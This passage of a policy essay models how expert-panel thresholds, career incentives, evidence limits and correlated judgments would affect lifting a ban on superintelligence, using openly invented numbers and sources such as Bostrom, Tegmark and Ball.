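Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that effective altruists' money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. If so, many of the people judging whether the danger from AI has passed have friends and colleagues whose jobs depend on the answer.

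The strength of this incentive depends on the job:

- **Funders** can move on most easily, because they can give to other causes. Coefficient's AI teams have more at stake, and they employ 43 of the 119 staff who work on grants.
- **Technical researchers** can usually get better-paid jobs at AI companies.
- **Evaluators** such as METR need companies to keep building powerful models, because otherwise they would have nothing to test.
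- **Campaigners for a ban** have the fewest alternatives. If they won, their next job would be to defend the ban.

The best outcome for the careers of most people who work on AI risk is that AI remains dangerous and companies keep building it under supervision. A permanent ban would end much of their work, except for those who could help enforce it. Career incentives may therefore inflate their estimates of risk, but they give most of the field little reason to want a permanent ban.

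MacAskill has already listed neglected problems that could become a new mission, including the welfare of AI systems, AI's powers of persuasion and the concentration of power in a few people's hands. A safety group could move to any of these without claiming that AI was still likely to kill everyone. A cynic would say the movement was making sure it always had a danger to work on, and the polio charity's volunteers probably heard similar criticism when it moved to birth defects.

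Career incentives also fail to explain why people became worried. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, makes this point about the heads of AI companies, who gave the same warnings before they had companies. It applies equally to the researchers who feared AI before anyone would fund them. He also cites a newer survey by Grace and colleagues (2024), in which more than half of 1,580 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. Most were academics without company ties, and few can have depended on AI risk for their income. Alexander is one of Lightcone's evaluators and so has ties to the donors, but anyone can check the survey.

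An incentive can sustain a belief that it did not create. Donors could weaken the incentive to stay worried by promising grantees a year or two of further funding if they publicly conclude that the danger they work on has passed. Donors would pay only if a grantee reached that conclusion, and worried researchers would have less to lose by changing their minds.

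## How a tilted expert pool would affect the decision to lift a ban

Even if few funders or grantees want a permanent ban, worried experts could keep a temporary one in place by declining to call superintelligence safe. The number of experts needed to do this would depend mainly on how large a majority the law required. The Statement on Superintelligence sets no figure, so the model below uses invented numbers.

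### How many worried experts it would take

Suppose a government asks a pool of experts whether a proposed superintelligence would be safe, and the evidence that it would be is good. A share f of the experts are predisposed, meaning that they start from a high estimate of risk and so need more evidence than others. Each of the other experts says "safe" with probability a, and each predisposed expert with a lower probability b. The expected share saying "safe" is

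a(1 − f) + bf = a − (a − b)f

Suppose 30% of the pessimistic experts in a pool would support lifting the ban, compared with 95% of the others. If the law requires 80% support, the pool falls short once pessimistic experts make up more than about 23% of it. If the law requires only a simple majority, they would have to make up about 69%. In general, the threshold is (a − q)/(a − b), where q is the required share, b is the share of pessimistic experts in favor, and a is the share of the others in favor.

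The opposite mistake is to lift the ban on a dangerous system. If the evidence is bad, unbiased experts might say "safe" only 10% of the time, while optimists in the pool might say it 95% of the time. The table compares the two mistakes.

| Share that must say "safe" | Predisposed experts needed to block a safe system | Optimists needed to approve a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 47% |
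| 67% | 44% | 67% |
| 80% | 23% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 94% |

Under a simple majority, optimists need a smaller share of the pool to cause a mistaken decision than the predisposed experts do. At an 80% threshold, optimists need a share more than three times as large as the predisposed experts do. With these probabilities, both groups need the same share, 57% of the pool, when the threshold is about 58%.

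The 23% figure depends on the other assumed numbers. To block an 80% consensus, predisposed experts would need to be 43% of the pool if they said "safe" 60% of the time, and 16% if they never said it. If they said "safe" at the rate first assumed but only 85% of the other experts did, 9% would be enough. Distrust of the companies could lower the other experts' share in this way, because the Statement requires that development "will" be done safely.

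More specific questions could bring the two groups' answers closer together. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, made a related point in a November 2025 podcast debate with Max Tegmark about the Statement (Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*). He said that the US aviation regulator checks many narrow claims, such as whether the metal in an engine's turbines meets a technical standard, rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that its plane will never crash. Experts who disagree about whether AI will take over the world might still agree on whether a system shut down every time it was told to. Ball doubts that the approach would transfer easily, because AI systems are so general that nobody knows which narrow claims would together show that a system is safe.

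### The advantage of the default

A high threshold favours the ban only because the ban is already in force. If there were no ban, 80% of experts might instead have to say "unsafe" to impose one. On the same good evidence, 5% of the unbiased experts and 70% of the predisposed ones would say "unsafe", so even a pool made up entirely of predisposed experts would not reach the threshold. Yet predisposed experts could preserve an existing ban if they made up 23% of the pool.

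Goodin and List (2006), in *Special majorities rationalized*, argue that the usual complaint about supermajority rules, that they favour the status quo, applies only to asymmetrical ones. A symmetrical rule would require 80% to lift the ban and 80% to keep it. It would favour neither side but would often produce no verdict, leaving someone else to decide.

In most places, companies may currently try to build superintelligence by default, so requiring strong evidence before regulating protects them. When California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the 2024 AI safety bill, he said regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Casper and colleagues object that too high a standard can prevent governments from collecting the evidence they say they lack, because it delays measures such as transparency rules. They also warn that a clean record can mislead, as Challenger's nine successful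 flights did before the space shuttle exploded in 1986. Critics of the consensus condition make a similar complaint about a ban, that it requires proof while making proof harder to get, and anyone persuaded by one complaint should take the other seriously.

Lobbying is one reason to make a ban harder to lift than to keep. *James Buchanan and Supermajority Rules*, published in Law & Liberty, argues for supermajorities where special interests are mostly on the side of passing a measure, as they are with government spending. AI companies would have an enormous financial interest in ending a ban, so this reasoning supports a high threshold for lifting one. The argument is weaker if organisations whose income depends on the danger from AI are lobbying to keep the ban. The article is also more tentative about regulation than about spending.

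A legislature could also reverse the default, for example by having the ban expire after ten years unless a majority of experts called superintelligence unsafe. Predisposed experts would then need to make up 69% of the pool to renew the ban despite good evidence of safety. But optimists could end a justified ban with 47% of the pool, compared with 82% under the 80% rule.

### How much evidence it would take

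The discussion so far has assumed that the experts vote only once. In practice, a government would probably ask them again as evidence accumulated, and experts who were worried at first could change their minds.

Under Bayes' rule, the evidence a person needs to lower their risk estimate to 1% depends on where they start. A person who starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, needs evidence about 25 times as likely if the system is safe as if it is not, because 1% is odds of 1 to 99 and 99 divided by 4 is about 25. A person who starts at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, needs evidence only about twice as likely.

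The next table assumes that each round of safety research takes two years, is independent of the other rounds, and produces evidence that is three times as likely if the system is safe as if it is unsafe.

| Starting estimate of risk | Evidence needed to reach 1% | Rounds | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 times likelier if safe | 1 | 2 |
| 20% | 25 times | 3 | 6 |
| 50% | 99 times | 5 | 10 |
| 90% | 891 times | 7 | 14 |

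If 30% of the experts started with a risk estimate of 20%, the rest started at 2%, and each voted to lift the ban once their estimate fell to 1%, then 70% would vote to lift it after two years and all of them after six. If lifting the ban required 80% support, the tilt would delay the decision by four years. If only 15% of the experts started at 20%, the tilt would cause no delay.

Differences in values can cause as much delay as pessimism. An expert who starts with a risk estimate of 2% but will accept only 0.01%, perhaps out of concern for future generations, needs evidence that is about 200 times as likely if the system is safe as if it is dangerous. For an expert who starts at 20% and accepts 1%, the figure is about 25. A government could reduce this problem by setting the acceptable risk itself and asking experts only whether a system meets it.

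In the debate, Tegmark put the chance of losing control of superintelligence at over 90% if companies remain unregulated, and Ball put the chance of an AI takeover that kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Taken literally, Ball's estimate is far below 1%, while Tegmark would need evidence about 900 times as likely if the system is safe as if it is not to bring his down to 1%. But the two were not estimating quite the same thing, and Tegmark's figure is of little use for judging a system developed under strict rules. Ball later wrote that he had made his number up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious, according to *Superintelligence*, The Cognitive Revolution's rebroadcast of the debate.

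Predisposed experts would therefore usually delay the lifting of a ban rather than prevent it, as long as they responded to evidence. The worried forecasters in the 2023 project did lower their estimates a little, mostly in response to events. But experts who were certain would not change their minds whatever the evidence. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* comes close to that position. It cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument that nobody can understand or predict a superintelligent system well enough to control it, and concludes that the problem has no solution. If more than 16% of experts held that view, the pool would never reach 80%, even if 95% of the others were satisfied.

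### Evidence that a ban could put out of reach

Ball's main objection to the Statement, which does not depend on anyone's pessimism, is that a ban on building superintelligence could keep researchers from gathering the evidence needed to lift the ban. He thinks they would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence, in a controlled setting, to learn whether it is safe.

Limits on the available evidence can make a delay permanent. Suppose researchers may test only smaller models, and every safe design passes all the tests, but so does one unsafe design in five, because its faults appear only at full scale. A safe design is then five times as likely as an unsafe one to have a perfect record, and more tests of the same kind add nothing. An expert who starts with a 2% estimate that a design is unsafe would drop to 0.4% after a perfect record and vote to lift the ban. One who starts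 at 20% would reason just as correctly but drop only to almost 5%, which is above the 1% needed to vote for lifting it. If 30% of the pool started at 20%, a rule requiring 80% of the votes would keep the ban permanently.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives a reason to expect such a limit. He argues that safety researchers can study only the precursors of artificial general intelligence until the real system exists. They can then examine it directly and use it to speed up their work, so he expects the fastest progress in the first weeks and months. A pause at that stage would improve safety more than an equally long pause earlier, but it would require first building something close to what the ban is meant to prevent.

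Even tests on the real system might be weak evidence. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 10% chance of causing catastrophe passes each test 90% of the time, and one with a 20% chance passes 80% of the time. It would take 28 passes in a row to favour the 10% figure over the 20% figure by 25 to 1. Such tests can identify terrible systems, but they are slow to settle an argument between experts who already agree that the system is not terrible.

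The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would restrict the evidence considerably. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose banning some research on AI algorithms and all new training runs above 10^24 operations, which is less than DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Researchers could still study existing models. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system because, once one exists, governments would have to control its use as well as prevent new ones.

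Their possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include an alignment field with a record of solving problems over several years and "an established consensus" that its methods would work on superintelligence. They also mention a cautious development project under global monitoring. This project could supply the missing evidence, but only if governments let it begin before the experts fully agreed.

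Ball sees a danger in letting only an approved group do the research, too. That group would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, and his worst fear about AI is tyranny. Tegmark would avoid a blanket exemption by treating AI like medicines, with companies making a quantitative case for safety to independent experts. He cites nuclear power, where a company must show before building a reactor that it expects less than one meltdown in 10,000 years. But AI researchers have no theory comparable to the physics that lets engineers calculate much of a reactor's behaviour.

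The decision also depends on the standard of proof. Ball objected particularly to keeping a ban until superintelligence is "proven safe", because he could not see how existing research would continue. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed the Statement, replied in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe. He thinks developers should instead have to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, because not building it also has large downsides. In the example above, everyone could vote to lift the ban on the basis of small models alone if the acceptable risk were 5%, but not if it were 1%.

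### Who gets a vote

The choice of experts could decide the result, since safety specialists typically give much higher estimates of risk than other AI researchers. The figures below are invented but follow that pattern. In every pool, 30% of predisposed experts say "safe".

| Pool | Share predisposed | Others who say "safe" | All who say "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety specialists | 60% | 95% | 56% |
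| All AI researchers | 15% | 95% | 85% |
| All scientists | 5% | 60% | 59% |

Only the second pool reaches 80%. The scientists fall short for a different reason, which is that many of them are undecided. If 35% of the unbiased scientists are undecided, excluding them raises the share saying "safe" from 59% to 88%. A government seeking broad consensus could therefore make it harder to reach by consulting more people, unless it first decided how to count those with no opinion.

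Rules on conflicts of interest could matter as much. Tegmark wants experts with no money at stake to make the decision, which he says would exclude people who work for the companies. Suppose a pool of 1,000 includes 400 company employees, 20 of them predisposed; 200 people from groups that depend on EA-aligned donors, 120 of them predisposed; and 400 others, 60 of them predisposed. The whole pool reaches 82%. Without the company employees it falls to 75.5%, and without either group it rises to 85%. Excluding only the company employees would therefore reverse the result. Excluding both groups would be fairer, but it could remove most of the people who have worked with the most advanced systems.

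Whether a panel approves a model also depends on the question it is asked. Ball imagined the Supreme Court voting on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, and predicted that the judges would unanimously say no. A panel with union representatives, asked whether a model might do harm or eliminate jobs, could reject the same model. Tegmark agreed that people had signed the Statement for many reasons, including religious belief and worry about unemployment. If "safely" covered all of these concerns, even experts with little fear of extinction might withhold approval.

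### Experts who decide together

The model gives an average, and a real vote could differ from it. If 1,000 experts judged independently and 200 of them were predisposed, an average of 82% would say "safe", and the share would reach 80% about 99% of the time. But predisposed experts who trained in the same programmes and read the same arguments might all reach the same conclusion. Suppose there is a 30% chance that all 200 say "safe" and a 70% chance that none does. The average is still 82%, but the share reaches 80% only 30% of the time.

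Correlation between experts' votes can also help to end a ban. If 300 predisposed experts voted independently, they would almost never reach an 80% consensus to lift it, but if they voted together, they would reach one 30% of the time.

Shared training is only one cause of correlated votes. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, explain that whether opinions are independent depends on how people influence one another and on the evidence they have in common. Even weak influence can change the result when the threshold is high. If a famous scientist calls a safe system dangerous and each unbiased expert has a 16% chance of adopting that view, the share saying "safe" drops from 95% to just under 80%, too low for an 80% threshold. The chance would have to be about 47% to prevent a simple majority.

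Experts who share the same evidence can all make the same mistake, even if none of them defers to another. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that many expert panels do not meet the theorem's conditions because all the members rely on a single body of evidence. If every expert relies on one set of safety tests, and such tests give a falsely reassuring result for one dangerous system in twenty, adding more experts cannot remove that error. Experts could therefore wrongly agree that superintelligence is safe even if none of them were optimists. Paying separate teams to design different tests would protect against this better than consulting more people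 about the same tests.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

Supporters of the Statement could accept this analysis and still want the high threshold. Tegmark accepts that societies have usually learned from accidents, as they did when they introduced seat belts and speed limits after the car. He thinks that approach fails once a technology is so powerful that even one mistake would be unacceptable. Nobody waits for a private buyer to misuse a hydrogen bomb before restricting sales, and in his view losing control of superintelligence would be worse than a nuclear war, which some people would survive. If he is right, a high threshold makes sense because it reduces the risk of lifting a ban by mistake, even though it raises the risk of keeping one by mistake.

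The argument for caution is strong, because a government that wrongly keeps a ban this year can lift it next year but cannot reverse an extinction. How much caution this justifies depends on how long the ban would otherwise continue. If wrongly lifting the ban were 100 times as bad as wrongly keeping it for one more year, a government choosing between lifting it now and waiting a year should lift it if the risk of extinction is below about 1%. If the alternative were another 20 years of the ban, the threshold would be about 17%, assuming those years brought no further progress on safety. Waiting for experts to agree therefore does more harm if they are very slow to do so.

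Bostrom argues that people would lose a great deal under a ban, because a superintelligence under human control could cure diseases and reverse ageing. If it raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, building it immediately would lengthen the average person's life, compared with never building it, even at a 97% risk of killing everyone. If it added only 20 years, the risk could be no higher than 33% for the average person to live longer.

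He also calculates when to stop waiting. In the simplest version of his timing model, if safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, people facing a 20% risk should wait about eight months. If the risk is 50%, they should wait about nine years and then accept a risk of 19%. Reducing the risk from 20% to 1% would take 28 years, during which about 1.7 billion people would die at today's death rate.

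These results depend on counting only people now alive, and including future generations would favour much longer delays. Bostrom says that his models do not by themselves support any policy. The models also assume that superintelligence is the only route to such long lives. Tegmark expects controllable AI tools to deliver many of the benefits, including cures for cancer. Scher and colleagues would allow specialised AI to continue, though they admit that their treaty would sacrifice some useful abilities. Better tools would reduce what people would lose under a ban, and an effective treatment for ageing would reduce that loss most.

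A ban could also last too long even if no experts were predisposed to pessimism. Bostrom compares a government at the end of a pause to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Decision-makers who are healthy and not yet old could reasonably prefer to wait a few decades, and a new group of the same age would then have the same preference. He thinks competition would normally prevent this, but a tightly enforced international ban would remove the competition. If the ban were loosely enforced, governments might lift it before the experts agreed, because they feared that somebody else was secretly building superintelligence.
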